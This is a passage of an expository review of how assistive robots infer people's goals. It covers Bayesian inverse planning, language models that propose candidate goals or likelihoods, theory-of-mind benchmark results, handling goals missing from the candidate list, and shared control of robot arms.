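With two candidates, the hybrid was about 90 times faster than exact inference. (At a million search steps per second, exact inference would have taken less than a tenth of a second per action, so that speed is optimistic for this kind of program.)

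The approximation may have scored higher than the exact calculation partly because the researchers measured accuracy as the probability given to the correct word. If the evidence supports one word at 60% and another at 40%, an observer who reports those probabilities will give the correct word 0.52 on average, while one who puts everything on the first word will average 0.60. Overconfidence can thus raise the score, and a method that gives zero to everything outside a small collection is likely to be overconfident. In *Research Statement*, Zhi-Xuan (2024) claims only that the method matches the accuracy of exact inference over as many as 800 goals.

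Every method had low accuracy, partly because the average includes early pauses, when the person had placed only a few blocks. A more thorough search raised accuracy to 0.186 for exact inference and as high as 0.204 for the hybrid, but took several times as long. It also made exact inference agree slightly less with human observers, so a designer who tuned a robot only for that agreement would have rejected the more thorough search despite its higher accuracy.

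Checking candidates with inverse planning helped most when the proposals were poor. The proposal method that completed random towers gave the correct word a probability of about 0.07 on its own. Adding inverse planning with at least five candidates raised this to about 0.16, close to the result with the best proposal method. So a designer may not need a very good source of suggestions, as long as it suggests the right goal at some point.

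### Beyond a dictionary

When a robot proposes candidate goals instead of listing them all, a very large goal space no longer makes each step slow, but it does make the right goal easier to miss. Suppose the robot draws 50 proposals after each of ten actions. If each proposal has a 1% chance of being the right goal, the robot is 99% likely to consider that goal at least once. If the chance is one in 10,000, this falls to about 5%.

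Block Words was a favourable case because the dictionary contained every possible goal and English spelling provided good cues. The proposal used a simple model that predicts each letter from the few before it, and the researchers added rules about towers that apply only to this game. They also had to flatten the word frequencies, because the model fitted poorly when it used those of ordinary English. People's guesses were spread much more evenly over common and rare words. In a kitchen, a robot would instead have to learn from experience which subgoals go together.

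*NOPA* (Puig, Shu and colleagues, 2023) used a similar division of labour in simulated apartments. A helper watched another agent do household tasks such as setting the table or loading the dishwasher. The five types of task had between 1 and 315 possible goals each, 661 in total. A neural network compared the current state of the apartment with its state at the start and proposed 20 goals. For each goal, a planner predicted what the agent would do next. The helper discarded a goal if the agent did something that wasn't in the plan predicted for it. When no goals were left, or after 15 steps, the network proposed 20 more.

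In one example, the agent walked toward the dishwasher, so the helper dropped goals involving apples and salmon, which were elsewhere. When the agent picked up a fork, the helper inferred that the agent was setting the table and went to get a plate.

The network and the planner both improved the inferences. Replacing the network's proposals with random goals made the inferences much less accurate. Without the planner, bad proposals stayed among the candidates and the helper took longer to reach a good inference. Keeping 20 candidates also worked better than using only the network's best guess, especially when the network had trained on 300 examples instead of 6,000. As in Block Words, the rest of the system partly made up for weak proposals.

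NOPA's check is cruder than the weights in Block Words, because one unexpected action is enough to remove a goal. That is risky with real people, who take detours and change their minds. In most of the tests, the agent was a program controlled by a planner much like the one the helper used to predict its actions. The helper did about as well in 40 short trials with ten people. But the network was trained on the same five types of task, so the study doesn't show what goals it would propose for someone who wanted to do something else.

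Some evidence suggests that people also use cues this way outside word games. In *Grounding compositional hypothesis generation in specific instances* (2018), people worked out a hidden rule from examples. A model that built its hypotheses from features of the examples matched people's answers better than one that made up rules at random and then tested them. *Computational Models of Goal Inference in Open-Ended Domains* (2025) moved goal inference from words to cooking and found that people's predictions correlated with those of Bayesian models.

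The candidates can also be more complicated than words or lists of objects. The system in *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) infers goals written as programs and checks them with a planner. But neither letter patterns nor a network trained on five household tasks would help much in proposing most of the goals people have. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues planned to use language models as a source of knowledge about which subgoals go together. Later systems have used language models to propose the goals directly. These include the system in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2025) and the robot arm in *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks* (Fu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), which is designed to revise its candidate goals during a task.

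## Language models as a source of goals and of likelihoods

People have written a great deal about what they want and how they try to get it, in recipes, advice columns, novels and complaints about flatmates. Language models learn from this text, so they can suggest goals for almost any situation, whereas the proposals in Block Words worked only for words. They can also express goals that no designer would have thought to list, such as "fill a hot-water bottle for a sore back". *Towards Machine Theory of Mind with Large Language Model-Augmented Inverse Planning* (Gelpí, Xue and Cunningham, 2025) describes this as an important advantage over lists of goals written by hand.

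A language model can do four different jobs in goal inference. Suppose someone fills a kettle:

- It can propose goals, such as making tea or cooking pasta.
- It can propose other actions the person could have taken, such as getting juice from the fridge.
- It can judge how probable it is that someone who wanted tea would fill the kettle.
- It can answer directly, by reading a description of the scene and naming the most likely goal.

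If the language model only proposes goals and supplies likelihoods, a separate program can apply Bayes' rule, and a designer can check each number. If the model is instead asked to infer the goal directly, its answer may not include any likelihoods to check.

### Replacing the planner

*MMToM-QA* (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model only for the likelihoods. Its system, BIP-ALM, receives a video and a written description of someone looking for something in a simulated apartment. It compares two possible goals, taken from a multiple-choice question, and each goal is an object, such as a plate. BIP-ALM turns the video and text into a list of facts and keeps track of where the person might believe the object to be. It then gives a language model the goal, the belief and the situation, and reads off the probability that the model assigns to the person's next action. This replaces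 an ordinary planner, which would work out how to search for each object.

In one example, Karen opens an oven that contains a plate and a cupcake, then closes it without taking anything. If she had wanted a plate, she would probably have taken it, so she is more likely to be looking for a salmon. BIP-ALM gave the same answer, but by a small margin. It estimated that her actions were 1.32 times as likely if she wanted a salmon as if she wanted a plate, which gives the salmon a probability of 57%.

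Jin and colleagues used two small language models, GPT-J and LLaMA 2, for the likelihoods. On 300 questions about goals, BIP-ALM was right 69% of the time with GPT-J and 73% with LLaMA 2, while people were right 89% of the time on a sample of the questions. GPT-4V, a much larger model that answered directly, scored 35%, below the 50% expected from guessing. On questions like the one about Karen, it scored only 4%. The researchers suspect that its answers rested on the assumption that people must want something from the container they have just opened.

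Most of BIP-ALM's success on these questions came from training the two language models further on 1,000 simulated videos. Before that training, the system scored 51% and 53%, so what the models had learned from ordinary text was of little use here. A larger model didn't solve this problem. *Who Knows What—and What Does It Support?* (Liao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) reports 48% for BIP-ALM with GPT-4o, and 51% for LIMP, a later system that extended the approach to social interactions. In both systems, researchers also had to choose the mental variables and the links between them by hand.

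### One inference, step by step

Gelpí and colleagues let the language model propose the hypotheses and the alternative actions too. They demonstrated their system, LAIP, with a story about two coworkers. Carol wants to book a restaurant for Alice's surprise birthday party but doesn't know what food Alice likes, so she watches what Alice eats on four occasions. The inference goes as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads a description of the workplace and writes 20 hypotheses about Alice's tastes.
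2. For each occasion, it writes six things Alice might do, given what is available.
3. It estimates how probable each action would be under each hypothesis.
4. The program compares a description of what Alice did with the six proposed actions. The wording rarely matches exactly, so it gives more weight to the actions with the most similar meaning.
5. It applies Bayes' rule and uses the posterior as the prior for the next occasion.

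On three of the four occasions, Alice could not have what she liked, for example because she was ill or had few options. If a café has only soup, someone who loves Thai food might eat it with probability 0.8 and someone who loves plain food with probability 0.9, so seeing Alice eat soup there hardly changes the posterior. The one time she had a free choice, she picked Thai food.

LAIP gave a total probability of 37% to the hypotheses that Alice liked Thai or Indian food, both of which were true. When the language model answered directly, it gave them 5% and put 62% on hypotheses about plain or comfort food. This is only one story, and Alice was a language model, but it shows how LAIP's separate steps help, by making the system estimate what someone with different tastes would have done in the same situation.

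A more controlled experiment used three restaurants in a small building. Someone starts where they can see that the Chinese restaurant is open, walks on until they can see the Japanese one, finds it closed and goes back to eat Chinese food. Gelpí and colleagues gave every method the same 20 hypotheses. LAIP assigned a probability of 48% to the ranking that best explains this route, with Japanese first, Chinese second and Mexican third. GPT-4o assigned it 1% when it answered directly, and 12% when it had to do all of LAIP's steps in one answer. When the Japanese restaurant was open and the person walked away from it, LAIP assigned this ranking only 0.3%.

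In a follow-up with ten routes and seven language models, LAIP used a separate request for each hypothesis. That is practical for 20 hypotheses, but 1,000 goals would take 1,000 requests after every action. Gelpí and colleagues suggest keeping a smaller set of hypotheses and revising it as evidence arrives, as a particle filter does.

### Actions the person could have taken instead

The Boltzmann rule compares each action with everything else the person could have done. Listing all of these alternatives is possible for moves in a maze but not for a person's actions at a party, so *Inverse planning of social interactions in relationships* (Chen, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to supply them.

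Participants read stories about two people in everyday situations. In one, a pair at a food truck either leave without eating, fetch a knife to divide a burrito, or take bites from the same burrito. Participants judged how much the pair wanted the food, how close their relationship was, or how far away the knife was likely to be. The language model Llama 3.3 was given the same stories and typically generated two to four alternatives to what the pair did. It then scored every action on how well the action satisfied the pair's desire, how much effort it took, and how much "interpersonal risk" it involved, such as contact with someone else's saliva.

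The researchers fixed the rest of the model by hand. The utility of an action a is

U(a) = w₁ · d · g(a) − w₂ · effort(a) − w₃ · risk(a) · (1 − I)^γ

Here d is how much the pair want the outcome, g(a) is how fully the action provides it, and I is the intimacy of their relationship. All three range from 0 to 1. Risk matters less as intimacy increases. The researchers fitted the weights w and the exponent γ to people's judgments.

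The example below shows why the alternatives matter. It assumes that all three weights are 4, γ is 1, and the pair's desire for the burrito is at its maximum. Sharing bites takes no effort but has a risk of 0.8. Using a knife has no risk but takes an effort of 0.2 if the knife is nearby and 0.8 if it is far away.

| Alternatives to sharing bites | Probability of sharing bites if I = 0 | Probability if I = 1 | Ratio |
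|---|---|---|---|
| Leave, or fetch a nearby knife | 8% | 68% | 8.5 |
| Leave, or fetch a distant knife | 41% | 94% | 2.3 |
| Leave | 69% | 98% | 1.4 |

Sharing bites is strong evidence of a close relationship when a knife is nearby, and much weaker evidence otherwise. If the language model's suggestions did not include the knife, the observer would lose most of the evidence.

Across six experiments with 1,554 people, the model's predictions correlated at about 0.99 with the average changes in people's judgments. The stories covered food and other situations, such as sharing a sleeping bag or comparing salaries. Weights fitted only to the food stories still predicted judgments about the others with a correlation of 0.98. But the researchers improved the model after looking at its errors, by giving some alternatives more weight. More importantly for a robot, each story already named what the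 pair might want, so neither the participants nor the model had to search for a goal.

### Letting the language model choose the variables

With *AutoToM*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove the hand-built structure as well. AutoToM begins with a question about someone's mind and a small set of relevant variables, such as a goal and a belief. A language model writes a few possible values for each variable, and the program discards those that seem very unlikely. The language model then estimates each probability for the Bayesian calculation.

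If the answer is still uncertain, AutoToM tries adding another variable or looking at an earlier moment. It adds a variable if this raises the model's utility:

U = −H − α × (number of mental variables)

H is the entropy of the answer, a measure of uncertainty, and α sets the penalty for complexity. If two answers have probabilities of 60% and 40%, H is 0.67. If adding a belief changes these to 90% and 10%, H falls to 0.33, so AutoToM keeps the belief as long as α is below about 0.35. The formula rewards confidence whether or not the answer is correct, so it would favour adding the belief just as much if the 90% answer were wrong.

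AutoToM can also confuse what happened with what the person knows. If someone moves the milk while the person is out of the room, a language model that reads the whole story may reason as if the person had seen the move. To address this, Liao and colleagues' PIP-ToM keeps a separate record of what each character could have seen or heard. It checks whether each event in that record supports or contradicts a candidate answer, and raises or lowers the language model's scores accordingly.

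| System | What the language model supplies | What the designers fix |
|---|---|---|
| BIP-ALM and LIMP | Likelihoods | The mental variables and the links between them |
| LAIP | Hypotheses, alternative actions and likelihoods | The order of the steps and the use of Bayes' rule |
| Chen and colleagues' model | Alternative actions and scores for their features | The utility formula |
| AutoToM | Possible values for the variables, and likelihoods | The kinds of variable and the rule for adding them |
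| PIP-ToM | Likelihoods, before adjustment | Rules about who knows what, and how far to adjust the scores |

Even the systems that can propose goals mostly did not have to in benchmark tests, because the questions came with candidate answers.

### Direct answers

Gusmão, Oren and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Goal Recognition with Large Language Models*, tested how well language models infer goals without a separate Bayesian program. They gave each model the rules of a simple world, its starting state, a list of candidate goals and some of the actions someone had taken. The model had to give every goal a probability and return the most probable goal or goals. They used four standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages, and the average number of candidate goals ranged from two to 20 across the problems. For comparison, they ran a conventional program that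 counts how many of the steps necessary for each goal appear in the observed actions.

| Share of actions seen | Counting program | GPT-OSS | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 67% | 47% | 44% |
| 50% | 69% | 77% | 45% | 36% |
| 100% | 99% | 97% | 79% | 45% |

The figures show how often the true goal was among those the method returned, so a method could raise its score by returning several goals. GPT-OSS returned several goals when given few actions. With 10% of the actions, it returned 4.9 on average, compared with 1.3 for the counting program.

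GPT-4o hardly benefited from seeing more actions. It seems to have relied on general ideas about which goals were plausible, and that was enough when there were only two candidates. With 20 goals in the blocks problem, it was right 41% of the time even after seeing every action. GPT-5.4 had trouble with long plans. In a problem about robots moving containers, with only about seven candidate goals but full plans averaging 52 actions, it was right 54% of the time after seeing every action.

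Surprisingly, GPT-OSS, a small model that anyone can download, did much better than GPT-5.4. This may be because it reasoned more. It produced about 7,000 to 11,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 produced about 1,200. The prompt also asked for the probabilities before the explanation, so a model that didn't reason before answering had to give probabilities without working them out. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the explanation first, but they did not test this.

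### A robot with four candidate goals

In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) tried language-model inference with people. A person and a robot arm built a structure together from nine coloured pieces. The person and the robot each had a picture of how the structure should look from their own side, and neither could see the other's. The robot considered four possible pictures for the person. For each, a small version of GPT-5.4 predicted what the person would do and compared this with what they had done.

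Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. They took an average of 5.2 steps with the full system and 6.4 with a version that did not infer their goal. With a robot trained by reinforcement learning, the average was 10.2 steps, but this is hard to interpret because four of the five students gave up in frustration. The average probability the robot assigned to the correct picture started at 25% and rose with each update, though there were only two updates per task.

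A difference of 1.2 steps among five people is weak evidence that goal inference helped. The participants may also have done much of the coordinating. When two language-model planners worked together in simulation, they finished within 15 steps in only six of ten attempts, whereas every human participant finished with both language-model versions.

### What goes wrong with the probabilities

Some likelihoods differ too little between goals to pick one out of a long list quickly. In BIP-ALM's example about Karen, the likelihoods favour the true goal by a factor of only 1.32, which is enough to answer a question with two options. If every observation favoured the true goal over each alternative by that factor, an observer would need 33 observations to be 90% sure of one goal among 1,000, compared with four at the factor of ten assumed earlier.

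LAIP's method of matching actions may flatten the likelihoods further. It uses a softmax to convert similarity scores, which can't exceed 1, into weights. Suppose what Alice did has a similarity of 0.9 to one of six proposed actions and 0.3 to the other five. The matching action gets 27% of the weight and each of the others gets 15%. Suppose also that the matching action has a probability of 0.5 under one hypothesis and 0.05 under another, and the other five share the rest equally. If the program adds up all six weighted probabilities, the evidence favours the first hypothesis by only about 1.4 to one, when it should favour it by ten to one.

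Language models can be overconfident too. Gusmão and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4o chose a single goal although several fitted the observed actions equally well. Its explanations often contradicted its probabilities. In one case it wrote that no candidate goal mentioned a certain block, when several did. It also tended to favour the first goal on the list, and all the models gave less attention to goals in the middle, where nearly all the goals would be in a list of 1,000.

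Small errors also compound over a long sequence of actions, because Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihoods. If a language model overestimates the evidence for one goal by 20% at each step, its overall estimate will be about six times too high after ten steps.

Proposals in ordinary language cause a different problem, because a language model can express the same goal in several ways. In Block Words, the program could merge two copies of "pink" because they were identical, but a program that treats each differently worded sentence as a separate goal will count the same idea more than once. Three of LAIP's 20 hypotheses about Alice concerned plain or comfort food. With equal priors, these would start with a combined 15%, while an idea that appeared only once would start with 5%. Dividing by the proposal probability would also be difficult, because a language model can supply the probability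 of a particular sentence, but the correction requires the total probability of every sentence that expresses the same goal.

The proposals may also be stereotyped. Gelpí and colleagues warn that a language model can suggest biased hypotheses, which the later calculation may entrench. Chen and colleagues told their model to answer like a "regular adult from the United States", which suited their American participants. They note that language models mostly reflect Western norms, and that instructions don't fully correct this. In some places, eating from a shared dish is normal even for people who hardly know each other. A robot there would need different estimates of how risky this feels, or it would mistake acquaintances for close friends.

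Wording also affects how well language models do. Earlier models passed classic false-belief tests but failed when researchers made small changes to the stories. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) tested models on new variations and found that those trained to reason before answering coped better. Claude scored 71% on average with reasoning and 50% without it. But every model scored zero on one set of questions, in which Adu leaves a flower on a chest and Lin moves it to a suitcase while he is out. Claude predicted that Adu would look on the chest. That would be right if the flower were hidden, but presumably Adu would see it when he came back in.

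### Whether strong models still need explicit inference

Better models could make the separate Bayesian calculation unnecessary. The results on the goal questions from MMToM-QA, the benchmark used for BIP-ALM, don't yet support this. Liao and colleagues report the following scores, where guessing would give 50%:

| Language model | Answering directly | With AutoToM | With PIP-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
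| GPT-4o | 32% | 69% | 90% |
| GPT-5.4 | 50% | Not reported | 91% |

GPT-5.4 on its own answered 98% of the questions about beliefs correctly, so it must have understood the scenes fairly well. But it did no better than chance on the questions about goals. With PIP-ToM, it scored slightly higher than people did.

Most of PIP-ToM's advantage over AutoToM seems to come from its rules about evidence, so Bayes' rule does not explain the whole improvement. When Liao and colleagues removed the part of PIP-ToM that judges what each event supports, its score on the goal questions with GPT-4o fell from 90% to 71%, about the same as AutoToM's. Removing the separate records of what each character knew lowered the score to 76%.

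Another of their experiments shows this more clearly. They wrote 50 groups of stories in which someone sees an object in one place and another character then moves it, sometimes out of sight. All the methods used GPT-4o and received the same written record of events. GPT-4o alone was right about the person's belief 57% of the time, and adding explicit inference with AutoToM raised this only to 57.5%. Bayes' rule can't correct a likelihood that depends on something the person didn't know. PIP-ToM scored 98.5%, but only 61% without its separate records, and it then gave the object's real location every time it was wrong about a hidden move.

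Gelpí and colleagues also found that strong models can do the arithmetic themselves. Given the priors and likelihoods, GPT-4o did about as well when it calculated the posterior itself as when a program did, though some smaller models did much better with the program. GPT-4o still needed to consider each hypothesis separately, since its direct answers were poor. For a strong model, the useful part of the Bayesian method may be the questions the model has to answer, such as what someone would do if they had each possible goal.

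A model that reasons at length might work through these questions without a separate program prompting it. GPT-OSS nearly matched the counting program in this way once it had seen all the actions. de Haan and colleagues interpret the gains from reasoning as greater reliability in finding the right answer, rather than a new kind of theory of mind. But reliability is a large part of what the Bayesian systems were designed to provide. Another option is to use explicit inference only during training. Liao and colleagues' MindZero rewards a language model using likelihoods from a planner, so that the model later needs only a single pass to infer someone's mental state.

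GPT-5.4 was the newest model in any of these comparisons, and stronger ones have replaced it, so direct answers have probably improved. But a robot also needs reliable probabilities, because some actions require more certainty than others. It might clear a path if there is a 60% chance that someone wants the kettle, but wait until the chance is 95% before pouring the water. GPT-4o's probabilities were often inconsistent with its explanations, which makes them a poor basis for such decisions. An explicit calculation shows which likelihood led to the result, though it does not make the likelihood correct. Liao and colleagues caution that PIP-ToM's final scores are not necessarily calibrated probabilities.

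None of these experiments involved more than about 20 candidate goals on average, so they don't show which approach would work better with thousands. Language models that answer directly would have difficulty with such a long list. A Bayesian program could compare a few proposed goals at a time, but it could find the right one only if the language model proposed it.

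## Helping when the person's goal is not among the candidates

A robot that considers only a few candidate goals will sometimes leave out the right one. Suppose someone wants to mend a leak under the kitchen sink, but the robot's only candidates are the cup, the kettle and the fridge. The person opens the cupboard under the sink, takes out a bucket and kneels down. Suppose also that each of these actions has a probability of 0.02 if the person wants the kettle, and 0.01 if they want the cup or the fridge. The three actions together then have a probability of 0.000008 for the kettle and 0.000001 for each of the others. These numbers are all tiny, but Bayes' rule divides each by their total, so the kettle gets a posterior probability of 80%. After three more actions with the same probabilities, the kettle's posterior would be 97%.

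This happens because the posteriors must add up to 1 across the candidates. Dividing by the total preserves the goals' relative probabilities but discards the fact that none of them explained the behaviour well.

Most research on goal recognition still assumes the list is complete. The definition Gusmão and colleagues use requires the true goal to be one of the candidates, and *GRAIL* (2026) describes a closed, known set of goals as the standard formulation.

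### Adding "none of these"

The simplest remedy is to add a candidate that stands for every goal missing from the robot's list. A planner can't predict what someone with an unknown goal would do, so the designer has to choose a likelihood. In the table below, "none of these" has a prior of 0.05 and a likelihood of 0.1 for every action, and the other goals share the remaining 0.95 of the prior equally.

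| Candidate | Prior | Likelihood of each action | Posterior after three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | 0.32 | 0.02 | 4.8% |
| Cup | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| Fridge | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.6% |
| None of these | 0.05 | 0.1 | 94% |

Over a long sequence of actions, the robot will favour "none of these" if the geometric mean of the actions' likelihoods is below 0.1 under every listed goal. By setting this threshold, the designer decides how well a goal must predict behaviour for the robot to favour it over "none of these". One natural choice is the probability of each action if the person acted at random, which is 0.1 if there are ten possible actions. With 100 possible actions, the threshold should be 0.01, because at 0.1 the probabilities would add up to 10 instead of 1.

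If the likelihood for "none of these" is too low, the robot won't notice a missing goal. With three goals and a likelihood of 0.01, "none of these" would get less than 2% in the example, and the kettle would still have 79%. If the likelihood is too high, the robot will reject goals that are on the list. Suppose someone wants the kettle, and each of their actions has a probability of 0.4 under that goal. With a likelihood of 0.5, "none of these" would reach about 60% after ten actions.

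The prior on "none of these" should reflect how often people want something that isn't on the list. In the games that Davidson and colleagues collected, about one structure in eight was likely to be new, so 0.05 could be too low for a kitchen. This prior also has more influence when the list is long. With three goals, the likelihoods of three actions under a goal must average 0.054 for that goal to become more probable than "none of these". With 1,000 goals, each goal's prior is below 0.001 and the average must be 0.375, so the robot would wait longer before helping.

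Even a well-chosen likelihood can't reveal a missing goal that starts with the same steps as a listed one. For example, if the list includes making tea but not filling a hot-water bottle, making tea will explain boiling the kettle very well.

Robots that plan with language models can include "none of these" among their options. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, had a language model write four possible next steps for a robot and added a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model gave each option a probability, but these probabilities were unreliable, so the researchers used 400 example situations with known answers to set a cut-off. In the simplest version, a designer who wants the right answer to pass the cut-off 90% of the time sets it so that the right answer passes in 361 of the 400 examples. The robot acts if only one option passes, and otherwise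 asks for help. If the right step isn't on the list, the person supplies it.

This technique, called conformal prediction, works even if the model's probabilities are poor, but it assumes that new situations resemble the examples. That would be hard to ensure for goals that nobody foresaw.

Without this calibration, a model may fail to choose "none of the above" when it should. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, asked a vision-language model to choose among movements for a robot. When all the movements were wrong, an uncalibrated model sometimes chose one anyway. In their calibrated system, "none of the above" means that the robot lacks the skill for the task, so the robot asks a person to take over and learns from them.

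A program can also accidentally remove the option to wait. In *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) told a model to wait whenever it was unsure how to help. But once the model has named the same object three times in a row, their program stops its reasoning to save time, and the model can no longer choose to wait.

### Low confidence in every goal

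A robot can also detect a missing goal without a separate candidate for it. As in the maze experiments, a model that lacks the right kind of goal tends to treat the person as erratic, with a low value of β. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses this effect to detect missing goals. The robot estimates β together with the goal. β is high for a goal that explains the behaviour well, so if β is low for every listed goal, the right one is probably missing.

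They tested this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table. The robot had 19 possible goals, each a different weighting of three features: moving efficiently, keeping the cup close to the table and keeping it away from a laptop. β could take nine values from 0.01 to 100. Twelve people guided the arm by hand. When they tried to avoid the laptop, the robot inferred the right goal with a high β from ten of the 12 demonstrations. When they tried to keep the cup away from their own bodies, which was not one of the features, the robot spread probability over all 19 goals at the lowest values of β.

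The method failed in two ways. When the person was in a different position, some of the routes that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and the robot confidently inferred that the goal was to avoid the laptop. The hot-water bottle caused the same difficulty. In another test, people tried to keep the cup close to the table. Most lowered it gradually, whereas the model's ideal route went straight down and then along the surface. The robot knew this goal, but a single demonstration seemed to fit it poorly, although all 12 together pointed to it.

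Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a low β can mean that the person's goal is missing from the candidates or that the model of how people act is wrong. They also expect missing goals to become harder to detect as the goal space grows, because some wrong goal will nearly always fit a single demonstration. With thousands of candidates, a robot would need to see the person act in many different situations before it could conclude that no candidate was right.

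The researchers developed a faster version for people who correct the arm by pushing it while it moves. This version has an explicit likelihood for corrections that no known feature explains, which it treats as random noise around the arm's current path. The robot never detects that a feature is missing if the designer assumes a very wide spread for this noise, because any particular correction then becomes improbable, or a very narrow one, because every real correction then falls outside it. The researchers recommend setting the spread with recorded corrections whose purpose is known.

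In a further study with 12 people, this version significantly improved the arm's final behaviour when people corrected a feature missing from the robot's model, and made no significant difference when they corrected a feature the model included. The robot still didn't learn the missing feature, but it avoided learning the wrong thing from the correction.

### Sharing control of a robot arm

A missing goal causes particular trouble in shared autonomy, in which a person and a robot control the same machine together. Someone with limited movement might steer a robot arm with a joystick, for example. Fine movements such as grasping a handle take a lot of effort this way, so the robot tries to work out what the person is doing and adds its own commands. The usual formula is

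a = α · a_R + (1 − α) · a_H

Here a_H is the person's command, a_R is the robot's, and α is the robot's share of control, from 0 (none) to 1 (full).

Many systems increase α as the robot becomes more certain of the goal. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) assumes that the true goal belongs to a finite set, and gives the robot more control as the entropy of its beliefs falls. In the leak example, if "none of these" were not a candidate, six actions would reduce the entropy to about a seventh of its starting value, so a robot that followed this rule would take most of the control and head for the kettle.

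Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, demonstrated this error with a simulated arm. They moved the arm along the best route to a goal that the robot didn't know about. The posterior of one known goal quickly rose to almost 1, which would have left the person with no control under a rule based on the posterior. Their own system instead estimates β for each goal:

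β = t · k / (2 · (λ + excess cost))

t is the number of time steps so far, and k is the number of separate movements the person controls at each step. The excess cost is the cost of the person's route so far, plus the cost of finishing as efficiently as possible from where they are now, minus the cost of the best route to that goal. The constant λ keeps β from becoming infinite when the excess is zero. The person's share of control is 1/β for the most likely goal, up to a maximum of 1.

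Suppose someone has made 20 inputs that each control three movements, and λ is negligible. If the excess cost is 6, β is 5 and the person has 20% of the control. If the excess cost is 60, β is 0.5 and the person has full control.

Eleven people tried the system in simulation. When their goal was missing from the robot's list, they made smaller errors with less effort than with a standard system that took more control as the arm neared the most likely goal. They did about as well as with no help, which is the most one can expect from a robot without the right goal. Each person then gave five demonstrations of the missing task. The robot used inverse reinforcement learning to learn a cost function from them and added it to its list. Its help then reduced the effort the task took. However, the system can mistake a very clumsy user with a familiar goal for someone with a new one.

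Newer systems use large pretrained models to cover more tasks. *SAPS* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does not infer the person's goal. Its robot arm follows a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements, and the person steers when the arm goes wrong. In one version, the model's share of control depends on the angle between its command and the person's. The model has 95% of the control when the two commands differ by 60 degrees, 50% at 90 degrees and 5% at 120 degrees.

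With a real arm, 13 people succeeded in 64% to 77% of attempts with different versions of SAPS, compared with 34.5% without help. But the system depends on the model being roughly right. A version with a fixed 50% share did not reduce people's workload in simulation, probably because in one task they had to keep pushing in the opposite direction to the model.

CASPER (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2025) does infer goals. One vision-language model lists combinations of a skill and an object that are possible in the scene, such as pouring pasta into a pot. Another picks one of them based on how the person steers the robot. The program makes several such requests in parallel and offers a suggestion only if enough of the answers agree. If the person confirms it, the robot does the whole step by itself. In a study with 13 people, the success rate was 88.9% with CASPER and 76.4% without help.

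The confirmation step prevents unwanted help, but not repeated wrong suggestions. Agreement between the answers is weak evidence that the right goal is on the list, since every answer must come from the same candidates. CASPER's skills are also fixed, so it could recognise a new goal but have no way to help.

### Adding goals during the task

Fu and colleagues respond to the missing-goal problem by changing the candidates as the task goes on. Their robot arm uses a particle filter, as the Block Words model did, with a language model as the proposal. While the person steers with a joystick, the system does the following:

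1. It turns the camera image into a written list of objects and their positions.
2. It sends this to a language model, along with the goals the person has already completed or rejected. Parallel requests each propose a goal in the form of an action and an object, such as Open(Oven).
3. It groups proposals that mean the same thing, and stops when it estimates that few new ones remain.
4. It works out how the arm should move for each goal, and compares this with what the person is doing.
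5. It helps if one goal has become probable enough.

The first three steps run less often than the other two because language models are slow. Once the person has opened the oven, the next set of goals might include putting food in it.

To decide when to stop collecting proposals, the program uses the Good–Turing estimate of coverage:

coverage = 1 − (goals proposed exactly once) / (total number of proposals)

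The model's next proposal is likely to be new if many goals have appeared only once, but the model mostly repeats earlier proposals once nearly all goals have appeared several times. The program stops when coverage reaches 0.95 and drops the goals that appeared only once. Each remaining goal starts with a weight equal to its share of the remaining proposals.

In this made-up example, one goal out of 20 proposals has appeared once, so coverage is 0.95:

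| Goal | Times proposed | Starting weight |
|---|---|---|
| PickUp(Sponge) | 8 | 42% |
| Open(Oven) | 6 | 32% |
| Pour(Coffee) | 5 | 26% |
| Push(Microwave) | 1 | Dropped |

Coverage of 0.95 means that the language model's next proposal has about a 95% chance of repeating an earlier one, not that the person's goal has a 95% chance of being on the list. A model that gave the same answer every time would reach full coverage after two proposals. If the model never proposed fixing a leak, even full coverage would not help the person under the sink. The estimate for Davidson and colleagues' games used the same formula, but its samples came from people. A robot's designer would need a similar sample of what people do in kitchens to estimate how much of the goal space the proposals cover.

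The program then updates the weights using the person's joystick command. For each goal, the likelihood of the command is proportional to exp(β · (similarity + 1)), where similarity is the cosine of the angle between the person's command, averaged over one second, and the command that would help with that goal. Similarity is 1 if the two commands point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle and −1 if they are opposite.

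Suppose β is 2, and the person steers exactly as someone opening the oven should, at right angles to the commands for the sponge and the coffee. Each update makes the oven 7.4 times as probable relative to the others. Its weight rises from 32% to 77% after the first update and to 96% after the second, which the program reduces to 95%.

This 95% limit lets the robot update its estimate quickly when the person changes goals. Without it, someone who had steered toward the oven for 20 updates might have to steer toward the sponge for about as many before the robot rated the sponge as the more likely goal.

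The robot starts to help when a goal's weight exceeds 80%. Even then, α is only 0.1, so the person can easily overrule the robot. Only the person opens and closes the gripper. If the person's command has a similarity below zero with every goal, the robot hands back full control. It also tells the language model that the current goals don't explain what the person is doing, so that the next proposals can be different.

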